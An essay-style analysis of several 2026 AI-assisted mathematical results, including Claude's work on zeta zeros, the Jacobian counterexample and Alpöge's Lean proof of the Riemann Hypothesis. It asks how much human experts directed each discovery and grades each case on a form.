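*How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a forum post about getting Claude Fable 5 to rediscover a known counterexample, recommends giving the model much more direction. Its author, who is not a mathematician, suggests telling the model to search in three dimensions instead of two, to look for a map that sends three points to one instead of two to one, and to avoid some standard ways of rewriting the problem. Each of these hints rules out a large part of the search, and the author could write them only because the answer was already public.

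People can also contribute expertise by steering a model, even when they give it no technical method. Willison (2026) reprinted messages that an Anthropic researcher sent to Claude Mythos Preview while looking for weaknesses in encryption. The researcher complained that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and don't try. The researcher also asked why Claude was not attacking a particular weakened version of the AES cipher, refused to let it switch targets, and told it to find something worth publishing. The messages gave no method for breaking a cipher, but it takes a specialist to know which attack would be worth publishing. Anthropic accordingly describes one of the results, an attack that halves the effective key size of a signature scheme called HAWK, as joint work by a researcher and the model.

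### The zeros of the Riemann zeta function

In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude proved a theorem about a related question, but not the hypothesis itself.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. It says that the zeros that determine how the prime numbers are spread out all lie on a single vertical line. For decades mathematicians had tried to prove that at least a certain share of them do. The record had been five twelfths, about 41.7%, since 2020. Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, raised it to two thirds, and to 67.25% with a better choice of test functions.

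That is not a step towards the hypothesis itself. Even if the share were 100%, there could be exceptions, because a few zeros don't change a percentage of infinitely many. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, said he saw no way to get from these methods to a proof, though he thought the result contained a real new idea. If the proof announced in November is right, the new bound is no longer needed, but the way Claude found the bound is still some evidence about how much people directed the work.

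The first version of the argument gave one half, and its outline is short. Take a long stretch of the line with N zeros at those heights. Let s be the number of distinct zeros on the line and p the number of pairs off it, since zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs. Each pair accounts for at least two zeros, so

s + 2p ≤ N.

Claude built a matrix, a square grid of numbers, that one can calculate either from the zeros or from the primes. Every such matrix has a list of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. Apart from small errors, the calculation from the zeros shows that each zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each pair off it. The number of positive eigenvalues is therefore at most s + p. The calculation from the primes shows that the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then says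 that at least N² / (4N/3) = 3N/4 of them are positive, so

s + p ≥ 3N/4.

Doubling the second line and subtracting the first gives s ≥ N/2, so at least half the zeros are on the line. Claude later replaced Cauchy–Schwarz with a sharper inequality that treats the zeros on and off the line separately. This gives s ≥ 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3.

### What Sumner contributed

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes two sessions. In the first, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again and told it to believe in itself. Claude answered that this was not a problem it could fix "by believing harder", according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of itself that each worked on a separate task. Two developed the key ideas and 13 contributed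 to them. Another 30 looked for new ideas but found none, 13 checked arguments, and two helped write the paper.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) includes transcripts that show the decisive step. Sumner had asked for "more ideas and directions". Claude listed seven and started agents on four of them. It told one agent, E2, to put an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line by counting negative eigenvalues. Within an hour, E2 had concluded that this count was zero wherever E2 could calculate it, which made the plan useless. An hour and a half later, E2 wrote out the opposite argument, which counts positive eigenvalues and leads to the one-half result.

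The copy of Claude coordinating the work thought E2 was probably wrong. It had three reviewers each attack a different step of the argument without seeing one another's work, and none of them refuted it.

The next morning Sumner typed "Push it to ⅔", his most specific message. Hugh Montgomery had obtained two thirds for a closely related share in 1973 by assuming the Riemann Hypothesis, so a specialist would have found it a natural target. Sumner is not a specialist and may have picked up the number from Claude's reports. He gave no method, and another agent found the sharper inequality.

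The published accounts disagree about how much Sumner did. Anthropic's post says his input was mostly encouragement. The paper says that he "guided the investigation" and calls him its human co-author in every meaningful sense. Live Science reports that he and Claude settled on an easier goal together after getting stuck, but according to the paper's appendix, the theorem came out of an agent's work on something else. On the mathematics, the transcripts fit Anthropic's post best. But Sumner decided that the work should continue after 650 failures, and he asked for a better constant when Claude already had a record.

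Claude also did much of the early checking. Its agents downloaded 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and they proved it again from scratch. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist look at it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Another Anthropic employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. None of this work seems to have added a main idea. A few days later Anthropic updated its post to credit earlier work by a mathematician named Aryan, which the literature search had missed.

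Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The transcripts leave out the model's private reasoning, and Claude wrote the notes that explain them. Anthropic also doesn't report in its post how many similar challenges on other famous problems failed. If 200 employees each tried a problem with a 1% chance of success, there would be about an 87% chance of at least one success, and the lucky employee could truthfully say the prompt was very simple.

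Even so, this is the best-documented case of a model reaching a significant theorem with little human direction. Andrew Sutherland of MIT called it further evidence that AI can do interesting research, not just solve the specific problems people give it. The result does less well on the cross-field part of the minimum test, because it combines papers on the zeta function with linear algebra, which every mathematician knows. The unit distance proof combined more distant fields, but people had given the model that problem.

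People then improved on Claude's work. Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, gave up on Claude's paper after a couple of hours because he found it too complicated. He read the papers it drew on instead and found a much simpler proof of the same share, along with some new facts about the zeros.

### The Jacobian counterexample

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false and posted a formula that Claude Fable 5 had helped him find. The conjecture is about maps that use only polynomials to turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, nearby points always go to different places, so the map is reversible near each point. The conjecture is that the map must then be reversible as a whole, which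 Terence Tao summarizes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* as local invertibility implying global invertibility.

Alpöge's map works on three numbers and has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Checking this takes only routine algebra. Within two days, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had confirmed it in Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

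The discovery itself is much harder to assess. Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for suggesting the problem. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem. Anthropic says only that the prompt included encouragement like Sumner's. On a discussion site, j2kun passed on a claim that the formula grew out of a related example that the Russian mathematician Vitushkin published in 1999. This is weak evidence because the claim came from a conversation with Claude. Another reader replied that nobody could tell whether the prompt contained that example, because Alpöge and Mathew had not shared their conversation.

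The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed by the find. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, he said there are a great many polynomials, which are hard for people to check but not for machines. That can't fully explain the find. Three polynomials of degree five in three variables have 168 coefficients between them, so even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 maps to try. Something had to narrow the search, and without the conversation we can't say whether that was Alpöge, Fable or an older paper.

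Humans supplied much of the explanation. David Speyer showed within four days that the map comes from sweeping out the tangent lines of a curve. Gao (2026) built on this in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, and stated in a footnote that the main idea and framework were his own and that Fable had assisted with the proofs and the writing. Alpöge could have answered most of the questions about his counterexample with a similar statement.

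### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes prize problem is, roughly, to determine whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, around 10,000 of the company's agents worked on it.

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, released related papers proving that a smooth outside force can cause a breakdown in some fluid equations. Buckmaster then alleged that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Hindustan Times, which reports both statements, adds that Alpöge had worked on the problem in a personal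 capacity. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

The co-authorship dispute is about which people deserve credit, so resolving it wouldn't show how far people directed OpenAI's agents. A judge would want to know who chose the version with an outside force, who divided the work among the agents, and what people told them along the way. Knowing that there were 10,000 agents doesn't settle the question either, because they might have organised themselves, as Claude's subagents largely did, or followed a specialist's detailed plan.

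The two teams also influenced each other at least slightly. Alpöge praised OpenAI's taste in problems and wrote that its earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall". A human mathematician benefits from learning that a problem is within reach, even if nobody explains how to solve it.

### The enzyme claim

Also in September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen responded that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

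If the group is right, specialists chose the subject and supplied much of the evidence. Claude may still have identified something in the findings that the specialists had missed. To establish that, a judge would have to compare what the group knew before and after the conversation. The same problem came up with Google's AI co-scientist and the biologists' related paper.

### The form filled in

The grades below are provisional, and those for the first case depend heavily on Anthropic's own records.

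| Part | Zeta zeros, August | Jacobian, July | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI), September | Enzyme system, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | 1: Sumner named the hypothesis, and Claude reached the related question | 1 or 2: a specialist suggested a famous problem | 1 or 2: a famous problem, but it is unclear who chose the version | 2, if the Copenhagen group is right |
| Supplying the approach | 0 | ? | ? | 2 or 3, if the group is right |
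| Steering | 1: encouragement and a target | ?: some encouragement | ? | ? |
| Building the harness | 1: a general coding tool | ? | ? | ? |
| Selecting among attempts | 0 within the project; ? across other projects | ? | ? | ? |
| Checking | 2: specialists checked after Claude did | 1: routine algebra and proof checkers | 2: Lean and outside specialists | ? |
| Recognising that the result matters | 0: Claude saw that it beat the record | 1: the problem was already famous | 1: the problem carried a prize | ? |

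The unknown grades, shown as question marks, matter as much as the numbers. The Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results answered better-known questions than the August theorem did, but they are weaker evidence that a model can work without direction. Some of the unknown grades could turn out to be zeros.

### How much agents do in everyday research

Famous results are unusual, so it helps to look at ordinary research too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original studies rejected both results. Those researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, and two cases can't establish a success rate. But the cases do show that agents can carry out the work without producing research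 that specialists accept.

AI companies publish figures about their own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at a hypothetical 60% of the tasks, they would have finished fewer than 30% of all the tasks without help.

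Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Claude leads this work under human supervision, so 26% is not the share it does alone. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of research. Either the work Claude leads is not yet what limits progress, or supervising and correcting that work takes up much of the time saved.

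The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are both self-reported, and they measure different things, so we can't subtract one from the other. We also can't treat either as a general measure of independence, because an intervention could be a one-word reply or a new research plan, and a model can lead a task whose goal someone else set.

### What should count as substantial

Human scientists get plenty of help too. A doctoral student often gets her problem from a supervisor, discusses it every week, and sends the finished paper to referees who may find a gap. The discovery is still hers if she had the main idea. A rule that disqualified a model for receiving any help would also disqualify most human discoveries.

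A fairer rule is that direction is substantial if a specialist had to provide it before the result existed. On the form, this means a score of 2 or 3 for the problem, the approach, the steering, the harness or the selection. Checking shouldn't count unless the corrections add ideas, because human work gets checked too. Recognising the result should count when it takes real skill. If a model produces a thousand claims and a specialist spots the only good one, the specialist has done something essential. This happened on a smaller scale with the proof that Ghrist, Gould and Lopez picked out.

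By this rule, people did not substantially direct the work on the August theorem, provided that Anthropic's records are accurate. They did substantially direct the enzyme discovery if the Copenhagen group is right. The other two cases remain open.

Encouragement is harder to classify. "Keep going" contains no mathematics, and if a short program sent it every hour, it would be part of the harness. But Sumner may also have been judging whether the work still looked promising, which such a program would not do. Researchers could test whether that judgment matters by having the program encourage the model on a hundred open problems and comparing the results with those of a person who can decide when to stop.

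A stricter rule may also be justified, because the best researchers choose many of their own problems and a superintelligent system must be far better than they are. Patel's original question was about a person who notices a connection without being asked. Under the stricter rule, a model would need a 0 for choosing the problem, and none of the four cases clearly earns one. Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg in July 2026 that the questions machines come up with are either boring or obviously true or false. The August result is slight evidence against this, because Claude ended up answering a good question that Sumner had not asked, though it was a well-known question close to the one he had given it.

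Some discoveries don't fit either rule because the person and the model each supplied something essential. Such a joint result can be a great discovery without showing what the model would do by itself. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians expect more of this "centaur science". Alpöge contributed part of the strategy for the Riemann proof. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes his statement that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

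The most direct way to separate the expert's contribution from the model's is to rerun the project without the expert's messages. The model would need the same training cutoff and no web access, since otherwise it might find the published answer. A single failed rerun would prove little, because Claude's first 650 ideas also failed. Comparing several reruns with the messages to several without them would show how much the expert added.

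## A full worked case: the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, posted a four-page statement on his website. He wrote that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. This result should be the strongest candidate for showing that a language model can pass the minimum test.

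### What the hypothesis states

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A formula found by Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, so it is off by 129. The Riemann Hypothesis limits how large such errors can get. If it is true, the error for primes up to x is at most

√x · ln x / (8π)

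for all but small values of x. For a million, this is about 550.

The limit comes from the Riemann zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which also equals a product with one factor for each prime. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and found that the points where it equals zero control the error in the prime count. Some of these zeros are at the negative even numbers and have almost no effect. Each of the others adds a wave to the error. If a zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows roughly like x^β.

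These zeros are arranged symmetrically around ½, so a zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7. When x is a trillion, x^0.7 is about 250 million and x^0.5 is only one million. A single zero away from ½ would therefore eventually make the primes much less regular. The hypothesis is that no such zero exists. The generalised hypothesis, which Alpöge also claims, extends this to a family of related functions that describe narrower groups of primes, such as those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

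### Why mathematicians expected something new

Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, but nothing people tried came close to proving it. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) surveys 165 years of attempts, from classical analysis to methods borrowed from geometry and physics. Many experts spent little time on the problem because they didn't see how to approach it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

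This is why Terence Tao had predicted that a proof would need new mathematics or a new link between areas. His prediction was reasonable, but a third possibility was that known tools would be enough for someone who could combine a great many of them. So we can't conclude that the proof contains a new link without examining it.

### From 6 October to 16 November

According to the newsletter thezvi, which reprints much of Alpöge's statement, the statement's timeline opens with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October. OpenAI's large release that day included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in a strip of fixed width. Earlier results had ruled them out only in a region that became thinner further up. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that this proof was one of the few results in the release that took more than one prompt.

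HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Alpöge began serious work on 6 October by applying existing methods. By 20 October he was trying several routes, including one through the distribution of primes. On 15 November he made the breakthrough by combining several methods, and the next day's entry reads "GRH" (the generalised hypothesis). The effort took about six weeks.

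He then waited to announce the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it, because Anthropic was about to go public. The company went public on 19 November, and Alpöge published the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it.

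Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two different ideas that both appeared in a toy setting, a simpler problem that resembles the real one. One of them was already "new and shocking", because it gave a very simple proof of a celebrated weaker result. He doesn't name either idea in that passage, but the timeline suggests that OpenAI's determinant was one of the starting points. He describes the new ideas in the toy setting as Fourier-analytic, meaning they break a function into waves. He then "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", and from there Claude did most of the surprising work.

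### Stepanov's argument

Alpöge calls his proof a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov's proof concerns a simpler setting, in which mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis. For example, we can fix a prime p, work with remainders after division by p, and count the values of x for which x³ + x + 1 is a perfect square. About half of the p values should work, and the Riemann Hypothesis for this setting implies that the true count N differs from p/2 by at most about √p.

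Stepanov's method uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point. For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Build a polynomial that is zero at each of the N values, with multiplicity m every time, but is not zero everywhere.
2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting multiplicity, so N × m ≤ D.
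3. Keep the degree down to about mp/2 + Am² + Bp, where A and B are fixed numbers.
4. Divide by m to get N ≤ p/2 + Am + Bp/m.

The last two terms are the possible error. One grows with m and the other shrinks, so the error is smallest at an intermediate value of m. If p is 10,000 and A and B are both 1, the error is 1,010 for m = 10, 200 for m = 100, and 1,010 again for m = 1,000. The best multiplicity is the square root of p, which is where the √p in the answer comes from. Applying the method to the values that are not squares gives the limit in the other direction.

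To check multiplicity, mathematicians differentiate the polynomial and see whether the result is still zero at the same point. There is no such operation for whole numbers such as 48, so Stepanov's method seemed to have no equivalent for the ordinary primes.

### The chain of theta lifts

Alpöge's substitute uses theta functions. The simplest one is

1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + 2q¹⁶ + …

in which the exponents are the square numbers. Theta functions have an enormous amount of hidden symmetry, rather like a wallpaper pattern that looks the same after many different shifts and turns. Number theorists call functions with this kind of symmetry automorphic forms and study them because their coefficients hold information about whole numbers. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn one automorphic form into another with a different set of symmetries. In a chain of lifts, the output of each becomes the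 input of the next.

In Alpöge's account, each lift in the chain imitates one unit of multiplicity. The length of the chain was still undecided. He wanted to control the von Mangoldt sum of length X, which adds ln p for every power of a prime p up to X (about 7.8 when X is 10). Under the hypothesis, this sum stays within roughly √X of X. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

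Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asked what else the length could be. Stepanov's argument explains both reactions. If lifts play the role that multiplicity plays there, the square root is the natural length by analogy. But proposing a chain that grows without limit is still bold, and someone had to make it work. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments but describes only this one.

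His description needs some caution, because he admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since published a 15-step explanation of the basic argument. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the argument links the distribution of primes to theta functions and to elliptic curves with complex multiplication, which are curves with an unusual extra symmetry. A central step builds objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large.

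This tension resembles Stepanov's. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁴ must be at least 16,384, just as a polynomial with many zeros must have a high degree. An upper limit on the number's size therefore limits its divisibility. Rubinstein's explanation agrees with Alpöge's outline on theta functions and on where the exponent ½ comes from, so the outline is probably right even if some details in the statement are wrong.

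### What the checkers confirmed

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. That is too much for anyone to read, so the case for the proof depends on whether the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis and whether the code proves it without extra assumptions.

The formal statement is unlikely to be faulty, because people wrote it before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the zeta function and its relatives to Mathlib, the shared library that Lean users build on, together with a formal statement of the hypothesis. The statement is short: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1 (where the function has no ordinary value), then the real part of s is ½. A mistake in the underlying definitions would be harder to spot, but Loeffler and Stoll also used this theory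 to prove a classical theorem about primes, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been wrong.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that Alpöge's code proves this statement and four related ones. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the hypothesis anywhere. Sutherland also compiled every file and ran other checkers. According to HeadTopics, nanoda accepted the proof after about 28 minutes and con-leche after just over three. In a third checker, lean4lean, five files hit a step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it.

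On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative jointly certified the statement and the proof. Mint reports that the checkers they used included Lean's own kernel, con-leche and con-ron. The last two come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The groups ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that no hidden program in Alpöge's files could interfere. Rubinstein repeated the checks and found no errors.

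Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges, but the same bug is unlikely to occur in checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. James Maynard of Oxford was already 98 or 99 percent certain on the day of the announcement, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The later checks leave little reasonable doubt that the theorem is true.

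### Towards a readable proof

Most mathematicians are dissatisfied with a proof that only computers have read. Maynard said they had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the code doesn't explain that at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand.

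Early reports said that Claude had also written out the argument in more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November Alpöge said the number was a joke he hadn't expected people to take literally. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage".

The garbage could be removed. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* explains that outside volunteers had cut only about 8% by deleting unused code, and their shortened version never compiled. Sernau and his colleagues had Claude expand all the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplify it, and repackage it. Some parts needed completely different arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and the people gave directions and advice.

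The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, and much of it is established mathematics that nobody had added to Mathlib. The 17 million lines are therefore a poor measure of how many new ideas the proof contains.

On 26 November Rubinstein finished checking the compact version and again found no errors. The 22 November version of his written account, which he is preparing with Claude and two other AI systems, ran to 265 pages but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and no one has fully reviewed either. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to other functions of the same kind. Root.cz reports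 that this code compiles but takes three outside theorems as axioms, which people still have to check against the published versions.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Fields Medalists, at least, are starting to understand the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, can't award the prize before the end of 2028, because its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

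### Masullo's draft

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a second attempt, by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had been working on the hypothesis for almost 12 years and had a manuscript of about 940 pages. He had used no AI, partly because he did not trust it with his ideas.

Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the proof credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said the paper was not ready for submission. Other accounts mention substantial gaps. Until specialists have reviewed a finished version, we should treat it as a serious attempt.

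Alpöge and Claude's result is still new, because the draft was unpublished and takes a completely different approach. But if the draft holds up, one person working without a machine came close to a proof at about the same time. Claude's advantage would then be mainly speed, and even that is hard to compare, because Alpöge had also been preparing for years.

### Is it new and useful?

The theorem is certainly new, but it is less clear whether the ideas behind it are. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof combined many things people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. In the same article, Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing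 techniques. Both spoke before the shorter versions came out.

The result is also useful, at least to mathematicians. Many theorems began with the words "if the generalised Riemann Hypothesis is true", and those that depend only on the version Alpöge proved no longer need the "if". In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast way to test whether a number is prime that was guaranteed to work only under such an assumption. (Computer scientists found another fast test in 2002 that needs no assumption, so this will not change anyone's software.)

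Tao disagrees in part. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying that people had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, and that this way of working is like strip-mining. His complaint is fair for 17 million lines of code with hardly any comments, but it is less convincing now that Rubinstein has extracted a 15-step argument from them. A result also counts as useful if specialists wanted the answer, and they had wanted this one for 167 years.

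### Does it connect separate fields?

The clearest connection is that Alpöge and Claude found a way to use something like Stepanov's argument, which belongs to the study of equations over finite number systems, on the ordinary primes. They did this with theta lifts, which come from the theory of automorphic forms.

These subjects are all parts of number theory and have long been connected. Riemann used theta functions in his own work on the zeta function. But the subjects are still far apart if we judge distance by how few specialists they share. Alpöge, who has a doctorate in number theory, says he has only limited mastery of some of the automorphic forms in his own proof, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

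The proof might also contain a shared theory. Hector Pasten, in Chile, said that a correct proof that people understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". People do not yet understand the proof that well. For now it passes this part of the test as a difficult transfer between neighbouring fields, which falls well short of Patel's example of joining nutrition research to neurology.

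### Who directed the work?

Steven Strogatz of Cornell thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. These descriptions are compatible because they mainly concern different stages. By Alpöge's account, he chose the ideas to combine and found the right setting, and then Claude took over.

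Strogatz had little information except the statement. Alpöge has not published his prompts or his computing budget, as Hindustan Times points out, and he did not say which version of Claude he used. Many grades on the form for judging human direction are therefore uncertain.

| Part | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | 1 or 2 | Everyone knew the problem, but it may have taken a specialist to see in October that it was within reach |
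| Supplying the approach | 3 | Alpöge says he had the two ideas and found the right setting for them |
| Steering | ?, probably 2 | He describes guiding Claude, but the messages are private |
| Building the harness | ? | He has not described the software or the computing power |
| Selecting among attempts | ? | Nobody outside knows how many approaches failed |
| Checking | 2 | Specialists compared the statements and ran the checkers, but added no ideas |
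| Recognising that the result matters | 1 | The problem was already famous |

A 3 for the approach counts as substantial direction, so the proof fails the fourth part of the minimum test. That grade depends on Alpöge's own account. He could be overstating his part, or Claude's, since he works for the company that sells it. If the transcripts showed that Claude had proposed the key setting, the grade would have to come down.

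Claude fails this part of the test, but its contribution wasn't small, since Alpöge credits it with the crucial steps. The test measures what a system does without a specialist's guidance, and we can't determine that from this case.

### Could another user have obtained the proof?

Alpöge had advantages that others lacked. After graduating in 2014, he told a Turkish television channel that his dream was to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, and he had spent years learning the tools he might need. As an employee, he may also have had a stronger model or far more computing power than a customer could buy.

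Jarred Sumner had tried in August with far less expertise than Alpöge, and Claude gave him only the theorem about two thirds of the zeros. His model may have been weaker, and OpenAI had not yet published its quasi-Riemann result, so this is only weak evidence that Alpöge's guidance mattered. Tao surmised in October that AI companies were probably trying as hard as they could to prove the hypothesis. If they were, their failure is better evidence, because they had powerful models and plenty of money.

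After the release, a user called jychang reported finishing about 70% of a shorter version of the proof with GPT-6.2 Sol, using a $100 subscription and a single agent. Nobody has confirmed this, but reworking a public proof is much easier than finding it in the first place.

Another expert number theorist with the same access could probably have obtained a proof, though perhaps not in six weeks, while an ordinary user in autumn 2026 probably could not have. Alpöge could make this much easier to judge by publishing his messages. Other people could then give only his first few hints to an older model that has no knowledge of the proof, and see how far it got.

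### How far the forecasts missed

Just before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for a proof around 2035. As recently as July, it had been for one in the 2040s. Some users seldom update their forecasts, so their real expectations may have been somewhat earlier. In October, after OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result was public, Tao suggested "maybe 2050" for a proof by people and machines together. According to Understanding AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of the year.

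Claude did worse. It put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and described any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. thezvi also reports that Matt Schwartz bet at even odds in December 2024 that a proof would arrive by the end of 2026, and won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt.

Some of these misses are worse than others. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the superforecasters may have been reasonable. A central estimate of 2035 also leaves some probability for 2026. But an event given a 0.05% chance should happen only once in 2,000 cases, which makes Claude's answer very hard to defend.

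The proof should still change what people believe about the pace of progress. Suppose someone gave equal weight to a fast view, on which a proof in 2026 had a 10% chance, and a slow view, on which it had a 0.5% chance (both figures are invented). The proof is twenty times as likely on the fast view, so this person should now be about 95% confident in that view. But a missed forecast can mean that the models were better than people thought or that the problem was easier. Masullo's draft, if it holds up, would support the idea that the problem was easier. We can't tell from either explanation whether Claude is far better than the best mathematicians, because a surprise depends on what people expected as well as on what the system can do.

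People can also overreact. Within a week, betting markets raised the chance from 5% to over 50% that someone would settle P versus NP, another of the prize problems, before 2028. One proof with an expert's help does not justify such a large change.

### Yudkowsky's warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that the Riemann Hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as an early warning sign of dangerous AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

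His best point is that the problem was chosen decades ahead. With earlier results, a sceptic could say that AI had solved whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it, but that objection is much weaker here. Choosing the problem in advance still doesn't remove the selection involved when an expert picks the approach.

Yudkowsky also expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. This is plausible, since developers already train models on tasks with reliable checks. But Alpöge has published the proof without the prompts, the computing budget or the name of the model, so nobody outside Anthropic knows what those methods were or how much they depended on him.

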